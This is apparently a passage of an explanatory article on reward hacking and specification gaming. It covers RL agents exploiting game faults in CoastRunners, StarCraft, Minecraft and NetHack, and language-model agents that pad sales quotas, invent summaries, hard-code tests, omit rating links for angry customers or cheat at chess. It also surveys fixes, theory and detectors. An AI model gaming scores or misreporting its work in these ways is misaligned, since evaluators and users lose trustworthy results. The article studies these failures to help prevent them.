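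ARC-AGI-3 limits the reward for such discoveries without forbidding them. In the Foundation's example, people take 20 actions to complete a level, and an agent uses an exploit to complete it in two. Without a cap, the squared formula would give the agent 10,000% for that level, enough to outweigh every other result in the game. With the cap, it gets 115%, the same as an agent that understood the level and completed it in 18 actions.

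## How do trained agents raise a score without making progress, and what stops them?

When a game score or a set of milestones serves as the reward, training can teach an agent to increase the reward without making progress, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Agents often find exploits that nobody was looking for.

*AI Finds A Way* collects first-hand accounts of agents raising a score without making progress. It separates faults in the reward from faults in the game or its surrounding software, and notes that the two overlap. A designer can usually fix a reward fault by changing what earns reward, and a game or software fault by changing what the agent can do.

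### Points that renew themselves

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each turn to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent's average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

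The score was both the agent's training reward and a measure of racing ability in an internal OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI had included the game because the team assumed that players with high scores would also finish the race. That is probably true of people, who hit targets on their way to the finish. Anyone who read only the benchmark result would have concluded that the agent raced better than a human.

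The exploit depends on the targets reappearing. If each target gave points only once per race, the boat would score nothing after its first circle. OpenAI suggested broader fixes, such as having the agent imitate human players or asking people to rate its races, but its post includes no tests of them.

Regrowing shields caused a similar problem in the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damage and kills so that the agents have something to learn from before they can win. Some enemy units have shields that regrow when the units haven't been hit for a while. In an account for *AI Finds A Way*, Samvelyan recalls that the agents passed up chances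 to destroy these units, let the shields recover, and then shot them down again.

The reward sizes show why farming shields was attractive. *Shapley Machine* (2025), which uses the same battles, lists bonuses of 10 points for each enemy defeated and 200 for victory. One battle has five enemies called Zealots, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield. If each point of damage earns one point of reward, a straightforward win earns 1,000 points: 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory. Each time a Zealot's shield regrows, removing it earns another 50. Doing this four times earns as much as the victory bonus, and a team that wins afterwards collects both.

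Samvelyan's team patched the exploit, though the account doesn't include the details. The patch may not have removed the incentive completely. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes the benchmark to build a lighter version, warns that an agent's total reward can still exceed the nominal maximum because health and shields regenerate. Published comparisons are better protected because Samvelyan and colleagues evaluate agents by the share of battles won. Farming shields can't raise that figure, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

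Designers can also limit how often an event earns a reward. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a Minecraft agent to imitate people in online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent was rewarded for each item only up to the quantity a person might need, such as eight logs or one furnace. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no limit, because the researchers wanted the agent to keep getting them. Rewarding repetition is harmless if each repeat takes as much useful work as the first.

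A softer limit reduces the reward each time an event repeats. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained NetHack agents with a reward derived from a language model's judgments about which of the game's messages suggest progress. They divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so even endless repetition adds only about 20% to the first reward. Without this reduction, agents fell into loops, repeatedly trying to use objects that their controls didn't let them use.

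### Markers that record something false

A limit on rewards doesn't help if the evaluator's program records an event that never happened. *AI Finds A Way* describes such a fault in the Minecraft experiments. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it. The player can't use the item, and the game doesn't log a crafting event. But the reward program checked the inventory, so it rewarded the agent as if the item were real.

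The trick ended the agent's progress because a phantom crafting table earns the full reward for a crafting table but can't be used to make a wooden pickaxe. Almost everything later in the game requires that pickaxe. The researchers thought this was the main reason their general imitation model failed to learn even the early steps toward a pickaxe.

The problem disappeared when they started from another model, which had been trained further on the first minutes of human play. They suggested that this model already knew how to make a real crafting table. Real tools lead to much larger rewards later, so a model that can make them gains little from phantom ones. The fault remained, however, and an agent with weaker crafting skills could have found it again. Counting the game's crafting events instead of reading the inventory would have fixed it more directly.

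Evaluators who never train an agent could have the same problem if they judge success by the inventory, as *EvolvingBrain* does, because a result verified from the game state is only as reliable as the variable checked.

In NetHack, one task is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier agents had made no real progress on it unless they learned from human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues combined the task's own reward with the one based on the language model's opinions, and their agent succeeded in about 30% of games. *AI Finds A Way* gives the figure as 40%. But the agent almost never left the first level, so most of these successes were recorded without it reaching the Oracle.

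Instead, it survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mould. A hallucinating player sees monsters in false forms that keep changing, so the agent approached another monster and, without attacking, waited for it to look like the Oracle. The test software recorded a success because it checked only whether a character beside the agent looked like the Oracle.

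The agent learned this trick only when it trained on both rewards. The task's reward alone was too rare for an agent to learn to survive long enough to earn it. The agent learned to survive and fight from the language model's reward, then used those skills to hallucinate because doing so earned the task's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition".

They fixed the test by requiring that the agent not be hallucinating when it stood next to the Oracle. Their method still solved the corrected task, but less often. In another experiment, they left the fault in place and reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning, and the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle. A run without an exploit is weak evidence that the test is sound, because a small change elsewhere can determine whether the agent finds the fault.

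### Bonuses for novelty

The developer Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore Pokémon Red, where badges come too rarely to guide early learning. As he explains in *AI Finds A Way*, his program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen. It compared each new screen with the closest stored ones and gave the agent a bonus if none was similar enough.

At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. It then stopped at a spot in the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. These combined in so many ways that the screen kept counting as new, so the agent earned more by staying there than by walking to the next town.

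Whidden fixed this by requiring screens to differ more from the stored ones. The animations then stopped earning repeated bonuses, and the agent explored the rest of the map. But a higher threshold can miss small changes that matter, such as a door opening. A designer could instead reward new positions on the map, which flowers can't affect, but that gives no credit for discoveries the agent makes while standing still, such as learning something from a conversation.

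Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent rewarded for novelty that stops in front of a television because the picture is always new. The problem is hard to avoid entirely because a novelty bonus has to reward things the designer did not list in advance, and some of those will be irrelevant.

### Wins that belong to other software

All of these exploits relied on a reward that differed from the real goal. In another StarCraft experiment, the researchers rewarded the agents only for winning, and the agents still found an exploit. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the reward was rising and training seemed to be going well. When the team looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent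 player, then took over and fought the battles for them.

The reward and the win rate correctly recorded the wins, but it would have been a mistake to credit those wins to the trained agents. Jev's complete games raise a similar question about how much the agent contributed, though Jev's developer gave it a guide on purpose, while these agents found their helper through training.

The team changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. In their 2019 paper, Samvelyan and colleagues describe a related safeguard but don't mention the exploit. StarCraft units normally shoot back at an attacker without orders, so the researchers replaced the agents' units with copies that don't. The agents then had to order every attack themselves.

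*AI Finds A Way* includes two more cases in which agents pursued the right goal through a fault in the game. In an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then found faults in the simulated physics. Seekers rode on top of boxes to get past the hiders' barricades, and hiders pushed ramps through the outer wall so seekers couldn't use them.

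In the second case, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the shooting game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing. This earned a high score in the imitation but would have failed in the real game, where such movements don't stop monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random so that the agent could not rely on the imitation's faults. Testing the agent in the real game also exposes the problem at once.

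### A bonus that circling cannot farm

Reward shaping is the practice of adding bonuses for intermediate progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, shows how to do this without changing which behaviour is best.

The designer first gives every state of the game a number, Φ(s), called its potential. A state closer to the goal would normally have a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

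F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally and the bonus is the change in potential. An agent gains points when it moves toward the goal and loses the same number if it moves back.

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T. With γ = 1, the total bonus is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

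Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. An agent that loops back to the same state therefore gains nothing, however many times it repeats the loop.

An invented boat race shows the difference this makes. Boats pass a bend, a lagoon and a bridge on the way to the finish, and reaching the finish earns 100 points. The potentials are 0 at the start, 10 at the bend, 20 at the lagoon, 30 at the bridge and 40 at the finish. One boat races straight to the finish. Another reaches the lagoon, then goes to the bridge and back 50 times until time runs out. The table compares the potential-based bonus with a bonus that gives 10 points for every move forward and has no penalty for moving back.

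| | Racing boat | Circling boat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing | 100 | 0 |
| Simple bonus | 40 | 520 |
| Total with simple bonus | 140 | 520 |
| Potential-based bonus | 40 | 20 |
| Total with potential-based bonus | 140 | 20 |

Under the simple bonus, each trip from the lagoon to the bridge earns 10 points and the return has no penalty, so circling easily gives the highest score. Under the potential-based bonus, the return loses 10 points, so the round trip earns nothing overall. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first round trip would lose about 0.4 points.

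The circling boat still keeps 20 points because of where it was when time ran out. Points kept this way can distort the agent's choices. Suppose the water beyond the bridge is so rough that a boat reaches the finish only one time in ten and otherwise sinks, and that sinking has a potential of 0. Trying to finish then earns an average of 14 points (10% of 140), while waiting at the bridge earns a certain 30. Without any bonus, trying would earn 10 on average and waiting would earn nothing.

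To avoid this, the designer sets the potential to 0 in every state where a run can end. The last step then cancels any bonus the boat has collected. A boat that waits at the bridge ends with 0 and a boat that tries to finish averages 10, the same as without the bonus. The boat still receives useful signals along the way, but they no longer affect which plan is best.

### What the theorem leaves open

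*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of a shaping reward that lacks this property. However, adding a potential-based bonus to the CoastRunners score would not have stopped the circling. The theorem guarantees that the bonus preserves the best behaviour under the original reward. If that reward is the game's score, circling was already better than racing and would remain so with the bonus. The designer would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing.

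The guarantee also depends on the program reading the state correctly. It would not have helped with the phantom crafting table or the hallucinated Oracle, because both times the program wrongly registered that the agent had reached a state. The guarantee does not identify whose actions brought the units to victory either.

A novelty bonus like Whidden's falls outside the theorem because it depends on what the agent has seen before as well as on where it is now. A designer can sometimes solve this by treating the record of past events as part of the state. If the potential is the number of badges earned so far, the agent is rewarded only once for each badge. It is therefore hard for an agent to raise its score by repeating milestones that a player can't lose, although it may still collect optional ones instead of finishing the game.

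Finally, the theorem compares the behaviours an agent could learn, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one. The choice of potential can greatly shorten training or prolong it. For example, if the potential measured straight-line distance to the finish, a boat might sail into a dead-end bay and be slow to learn that it has to come back out.

### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a broader question: when can improving a proxy never make things worse by the true reward? They compare policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Let J_proxy and J_true be the average totals that a policy earns under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

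J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no switch between two policies does this, the proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any gain in the proxy means at least one more of the counted rooms is clean, which makes up for the point lost if the kitchen is left dirty.

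This changes when chance is involved. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first robot scores 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the worse robot gets the higher score. The same could happen with a list of milestones that leaves out one important event.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the agent can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, so in practice a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping with the correction for end states preserves this ranking because it shifts every policy's total reward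 by the same amount.

The result is less discouraging for evaluation, because an evaluator with five finished agents only needs a metric that orders those five correctly, not every agent that anyone could build. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable pair of rewards in which neither reward is useless and the two don't rank the policies identically. But an evaluator can't tell from this whether a particular metric belongs to such a pair.

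The definition is also strict in a way that may exaggerate the danger. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad switch exists anywhere, even if no training run would ever make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this too restrictive and proposes comparing the trained agent with a reference policy, such as an agent's behaviour before training. The proxy must first go along with the true reward to some degree under the reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, hacking then occurs if

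J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

In CoastRunners, the reference could be ordinary human play. The boat that maximises its score never finishes the race, so it does worse than the reference and counts as a hack. A boat that makes a few detours for targets but finishes more often than people do would not count, even though a better racer would skip the detours. This seems closer to what most people mean by gaming a score, but what counts as a hack now depends on whose play is the reference.

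### Does a better learner exploit more?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a fault in the reward can become more serious as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. The Oracle agent fits this argument, since the fault had been in the test all along but only an agent that could survive for thousands of turns could exploit it.

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested the idea in 2022 with small networks trained for single tasks. They wrote faulty rewards for several environments and varied the agents' abilities, for example by using larger networks or longer training. The more capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, smaller networks let a car join the motorway, while larger ones kept it waiting on the slip road and never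 let it merge. This raised the average speed because merging would have slowed the other cars.

Skalse and colleagues report that hacking occurred in five of the nine settings that the 2022 study examined. It was common but not inevitable, even with rewards that the researchers had chosen for their faults. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising. An evaluator who checked only early training would have seen nothing wrong.

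Greater ability can also make an exploit less useful. The Minecraft model that could make real tools did not need phantom ones. In NetHack, agents trained on the game score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills the agent could have made. Agents trained only on the language model's judgments killed it in 33.4% of games, with wide variation between runs, and still scored higher. An exploit is most likely to last when the agent can carry it out but can't yet score more by playing as intended, or when no intended strategy scores as well.

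Researchers discovered the problems with the Oracle, the flowers and the StarCraft boundary by examining what the agent did, not from the reward. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors meant to automate this kind of check. One raises an alarm when the proxy and the true objective stop moving together. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the detectors caught 81.7% of the real cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

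The study's countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the detectors had labelled most of the study's 15,247 episodes. More fundamentally, a detector needs a measurement of the true objective to detect that the proxy has diverged from it, and designers often use a proxy because they don't have that measurement.

### Metrics that nobody trains on

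Keeping a metric out of the reward doesn't fully protect it, because developers still compare versions of an agent, keep the ones that score well and build on them. Skalse and colleagues' definition of optimisation covers this practice, since it includes any search that produces a series of candidates and tends to move toward higher scores. For example, a person who tries 50 prompts and keeps the best is running such a search.

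In the Minecraft project, the researchers tried reinforcement learning from two starting models, one that had practised building houses and one that had practised the opening of the game. They chose the second for their main experiments because it was more likely to smelt an iron ingot. Smelting iron was already part of the reward, and they also used it as a milestone for choosing between models. This was sensible because iron is needed to reach a diamond pickaxe. But if the program had misread iron ingots as it did crafting tables, the researchers might have chosen the wrong model.

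Selecting by score can cause two problems. The first is that the best score may be partly luck. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a harness, each with a true average progress of 30%, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 results will be about 34% on average. If the team runs the winner again on new games, its result will fall back to about 30%.

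Rerunning the chosen version on new games won't reveal the second problem, because farming points works in those games too. Suppose one version in a hundred farms points, and that farming always scores higher than honest play. A team that tests a single version has a 1% chance of ending up with a farmer. If it tests 100 versions and keeps the highest scorer, the chance is 63%, and with 300 versions it is 95%. A score can shape behaviour in this way even when no algorithm trains on it, as it did when some entrants to the NetHack Challenge wrote bots that stayed on the early levels.

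Developers' selection among versions of an agent usually inflates scores less than training does. Training changes the agent itself, while selection only picks among existing versions. Training also draws on far more games than a team could compare by hand; the Minecraft agent played about 1.4 million during reinforcement learning. But when many teams use the same metric for years, the effects of their choices add up. A team can reduce the risk by choosing between versions with one metric and also reporting another that it has not used for tuning, such as tuning on points in NetHack and reporting depth as well. It also helps to state how many versions the team tried and to publish recordings of the chosen version's games, since a viewer can see within a minute that a boat is going in circles.

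## Do language-model agents pursue the score at the expense of the goal?

The agent that drove a boat in circles in CoastRunners received only the screen and the score, so it had no information that the goal was to race. A language model is trained on text that describes races, and its prompt can include an instruction such as "complete laps". If it still collects points without racing, missing information about the goal is a less likely explanation, although the model may have misinterpreted the game or lacked the skill to do better.

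A high score and a poor result are therefore not enough to show that an agent pursued the score at the expense of the goal. The agent must also have known what raised the score and what its users wanted, and then pursued the score when the two conflicted. Few experiments establish all of this.

### The safety gridworlds in text

In 2017, DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid one cell at a time. Five have both a visible reward, which the game gives the agent, and a hidden one, which reflects what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) drew the grids as text and had four language models play each puzzle 100 times, with up to 50 steps per game.

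In Boat Race, the agent gets visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The visible reward deducts points for taking it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always does. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The table gives the average visible reward, followed by the average hidden reward.

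| Model | Boat Race | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 / −14.0 | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 / 12.7 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 / −9.1 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 / 48.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears without training on the task. The gaps in the last two columns are real, but they are weak evidence that the models were pursuing a score, because the prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the reward. The researchers left both out so that the models would not recognise a well-known safety test and imitate good behaviour. Each prompt contained only the grid, the symbol for the model's position, the model's recent moves and the four available directions.

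In Absent Supervisor, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the lack of supervision would take the shortcut more often when unsupervised. These models were probably just taking the shortest route, and the gap appeared because the visible reward ignored some of the violations.

GPT-5-mini's play in Boat Race looks more like that of the CoastRunners boat. In one game it ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, even though it had noted in its written reasoning that it had been oscillating. But it was more likely stuck than gaming the reward, because oscillating was also a poor way to earn visible reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more than twice as much, so the model that did best on the goal also earned the most visible reward.

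Çağatan and Zhao read the models' moves and reasoning to separate gaming the score from misunderstanding, and found that one apparent success came from a misunderstanding. In Safe Interruptibility, a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down, and a safe agent does not try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden reward, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the "I" for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

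They also told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without being told. They infer that unclear instructions were not the main cause of the failure. However, stating the goal closed more than half of the gap in hidden reward between the two models. The rest looks like a lack of skill, because even with the goal stated, the Instruct model's visible reward was only 6.8, and an agent gaming the visible reward should at least score well on it.

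### Training on the visible reward

The training experiments give clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the visible reward. Before training, all four did badly on both the visible and hidden rewards. In Boat Race, the two largest learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which raised their visible reward to about 22 but left their hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned a visible reward of 24 by completing laps, so racing paid only slightly more than stepping back and forth, which is much easier to discover.

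In Absent Supervisor, training greatly improved both of the largest model's rewards but also opened a gap of about 15 points between them. The visible reward reached about 40 and the hidden reward rose from −62.5 to about 25, although the researchers ran out of budget before training had settled. They describe training as failing to improve hidden performance, which seems too harsh for this model.

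The researchers gave the model a longer record of its own moves, credited individual steps more precisely, and added a bonus for varied output, but these standard remedies made little difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. They argue that a language model is competent enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries the alternative that training would need to reinforce.

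In another puzzle, Island Navigation, the visible and hidden rewards are identical, but the smaller models still learned to walk into the water. This ended the game early, which lost them fewer points than wandering around without finding the goal. Bad behaviour after training therefore doesn't prove that the reward and the goal differed.

### Agents that know how they are scored

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests agents that have more information about their task. It counts an action as gaming if it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. None of the paper's eight settings is a game, but several work like one, with a visible target and an easy way to reach it dishonestly.

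In the sales setting, the agent has recorded $440,000 of a $485,000 quota on the last day of the quarter. Its emails contain one valid sale, worth $30,024, and others it should not record, including one that belongs to a colleague. Recording only the valid sale leaves the agent about $15,000 short, so reaching the quota counts as gaming the task. In a data-entry setting, one of the articles the agent has to summarise is an empty file, and inventing a summary that passes the format check counts as gaming. In two coding settings, one of the tests requires a wrong answer, so passing every test counts as gaming.

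The customer-service setting separates gaming from carelessness particularly well. The agent has to give every customer a link for rating its performance. The gaming rate is how much more often it leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, so an agent that forgets equally often with both gets a rate of zero. A similar comparison, with and without the supervisor, would have made the gridworld result easier to interpret.

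Every leading model tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning greatly increased gaming. The researchers compared four pairs of open models, in which developers had used this training to make the second model from the first. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of this kind of training uses coding problems. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

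Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All the models with adjustable reasoning gamed more at the high setting than at the low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at the high setting. More reasoning evidently helps some agents find exploits, but it can also give an agent a chance to reconsider using them.

Some of these settings leave the agent no honest way to succeed, but Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks that do have honest solutions, in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relied less on reinforcement learning afterwards. Closing off the shortcuts reduced exploits by 88% without making the models less successful.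 Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean that a model never looks for shortcuts.

In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model explicitly justified it in its reasoning, often presenting the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. These exploits were therefore probably not accidents, but the justifications don't show that the model knew its users would object. Even models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used more on harder versions. If this holds in games, exploits should be most common on long tasks where honest progress is slow. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes cheated at chess.

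### What points leave out

An agent can also earn its points legitimately while doing things an evaluator would want to know about. In a text adventure, for example, one player may get through a gate by persuading the guard and another by killing him, and both reach the same checkpoint.

Alexander Pan and others designed MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark released in 2023, to measure this. It consists of 134 text adventures in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels on the actions record the game's points and achievements, along with ethical violations (such as deception and stealing), gains in power, and harm to other characters' well-being (disutility).

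In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several agents on ten of these games, chosen because they cover the widest range of ethical labels. The paper reports violations and disutility relative to an agent that chooses at random, whose values are set to 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 |
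| Trained on points, with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, a language model | 12.8 | 104 | 98 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, asked to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 101 |

The agent trained on points earned about two and a half times as many as the random agent and committed 62% more violations. The artificial conscience is a second model that estimates how harmful each action is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the training method lowers the action's value:

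Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, and λ is the size of the penalty. With the penalty, the agent kept 93% of its points, and its violations fell almost to the random level of 100. Most of the extra harm was therefore unnecessary for earning points, and the agent caused it because the scoring didn't penalize it. The random level is still far from harmless, since random players also steal and kill.

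Mujtaba and colleagues' own method needs no retraining. It mixes the trained agent's preferences with those of a program that predicts harmful actions:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_harm-avoiding(a)

With α = 0.5, violations were at the random level, but the agent earned only 15.6 points. The method is more flexible than the conscience because a user can choose which kind of harm to avoid and how strongly. But here the agent lost nearly half of the points for about the same overall number of violations.

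The language model's low figures are weak evidence of restraint. It scored barely more points than random play, and an agent that is ineffective at pursuing points won't do much harm in the attempt.

### Progress and harm in TextQuests

Stronger language models have since played text adventures, in which the player types commands. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 games that Infocom published in the 1980s, some of which take people more than 30 hours. It replaces the games' own points with a list of checkpoints, because Infocom often awarded points for exploring. In Moonmist and The Witness, for instance, a player can finish the story without the maximum score.

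The benchmark reports two averages over the N = 25 games:

Progress = (1/N) Σ P_g  Harm = (1/N) Σ H_g

P_g is the largest percentage of checkpoints the agent completed at any time in game g. To get H_g, the researchers rate each harmful action by severity and add up the ratings for the whole game. The table shows some of their results after at most 500 steps, with and without Infocom's official hint booklets.

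| Model | Progress, no hints (%) | Progress, hints (%) | Harm, no hints | Harm, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

No model finished a game without hints, and GPT-5 finished five with them. Newer models would probably get further, but these results show why it helps to report progress and harm separately. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, yet Grok 4's harm score was 63% higher, a difference that progress figures alone would have hidden. With hints, o3 nearly doubled its progress while its harm score fell slightly, so greater progress evidently doesn't have to come with more harm.

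*TextQuests* (2025), Hugging Face's short introduction to the benchmark, presents the harm score as a measure of an agent's overall tendency to act harmfully. The score is a total, so it needs to be interpreted with care. Llama 4 Scout has the lowest total in the table, but it saw the least of the games and may have had fewer opportunities to do harm. The total also grows with run length, so Phan and colleagues recommend dividing it by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

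In the longer runs without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about two and a half times as much harm per step between steps 500 and 800 as in the first 500 steps, even though it had nearly stopped advancing. Its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4% over those 300 steps, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. GPT-5's harm per step fell slightly over the same period. Gemini may have kept repeating a harmful action that didn't work, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

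Some of the harm may also be necessary, if a puzzle can only be solved by attacking someone. A harm score for an ideal walkthrough would show how much harm each game requires. Agents can also return to any earlier point in the game, and the total presumably includes harmful actions that they later undid. A person who knows that the game is saved may likewise try a cruel option out of curiosity.

The Center for AI Safety, where the benchmark's developers work, also scores capability and risk separately in its public comparison of leading models. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the comparison has separate leaderboards for text, vision and risks. Combining capability and risk in one number would require deciding how much progress makes up for a given amount of harm.

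### Faults in the instruction and faults in the agent

An agent that maximises points is sometimes just following its instructions. If it is told to get the highest possible score in NetHack, an agent that stays on the early levels killing monsters may be following that instruction well. An evaluator who wanted it to descend should have said so. The TextQuests instructions give the maximum score and tell the agent to finish the game, but they don't mention harm, so an agent with a high harm score hasn't disobeyed them.

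The reply is weaker when the instruction also conveys the goal, or when any reasonable reader would know what it left out. An employee told to meet a sales quota knows not to take credit for a colleague's sale. Language models are useful largely because they can fill in such gaps, so failing to is partly a fault in the agent, even if the instruction could have been better.

An evaluator can estimate how much of an agent's gaming comes from unclear instructions by clarifying them and running the agent again. In the standard sales setting, the instructions call the quota the agent's "top priority" and tell it to "avoid" large discounts. The stricter version forbids the agent to give such discounts, record unconfirmed sales or claim other people's sales. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the stricter instructions reduced gaming almost to zero. The models could follow the rules, so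 much of their earlier gaming probably came from how the standard instructions weighed the quota against those rules.

Permission to fail can also help. When agents in the data-entry setting were told to skip any task that turned out to be impossible, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which was at 7%. Even without that instruction, agents could have passed the check honestly with a note of the right length saying that the file was empty.

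In the coding settings, the researchers told the models not to write code for specific test cases and to report any test that was wrong, but gaming fell much less than in the sales setting. The gaming that remained is harder to blame on the instructions, because they clearly prohibited it. Evaluators can also give such specific warnings only when they already know the exploit, and in a large game they often don't.

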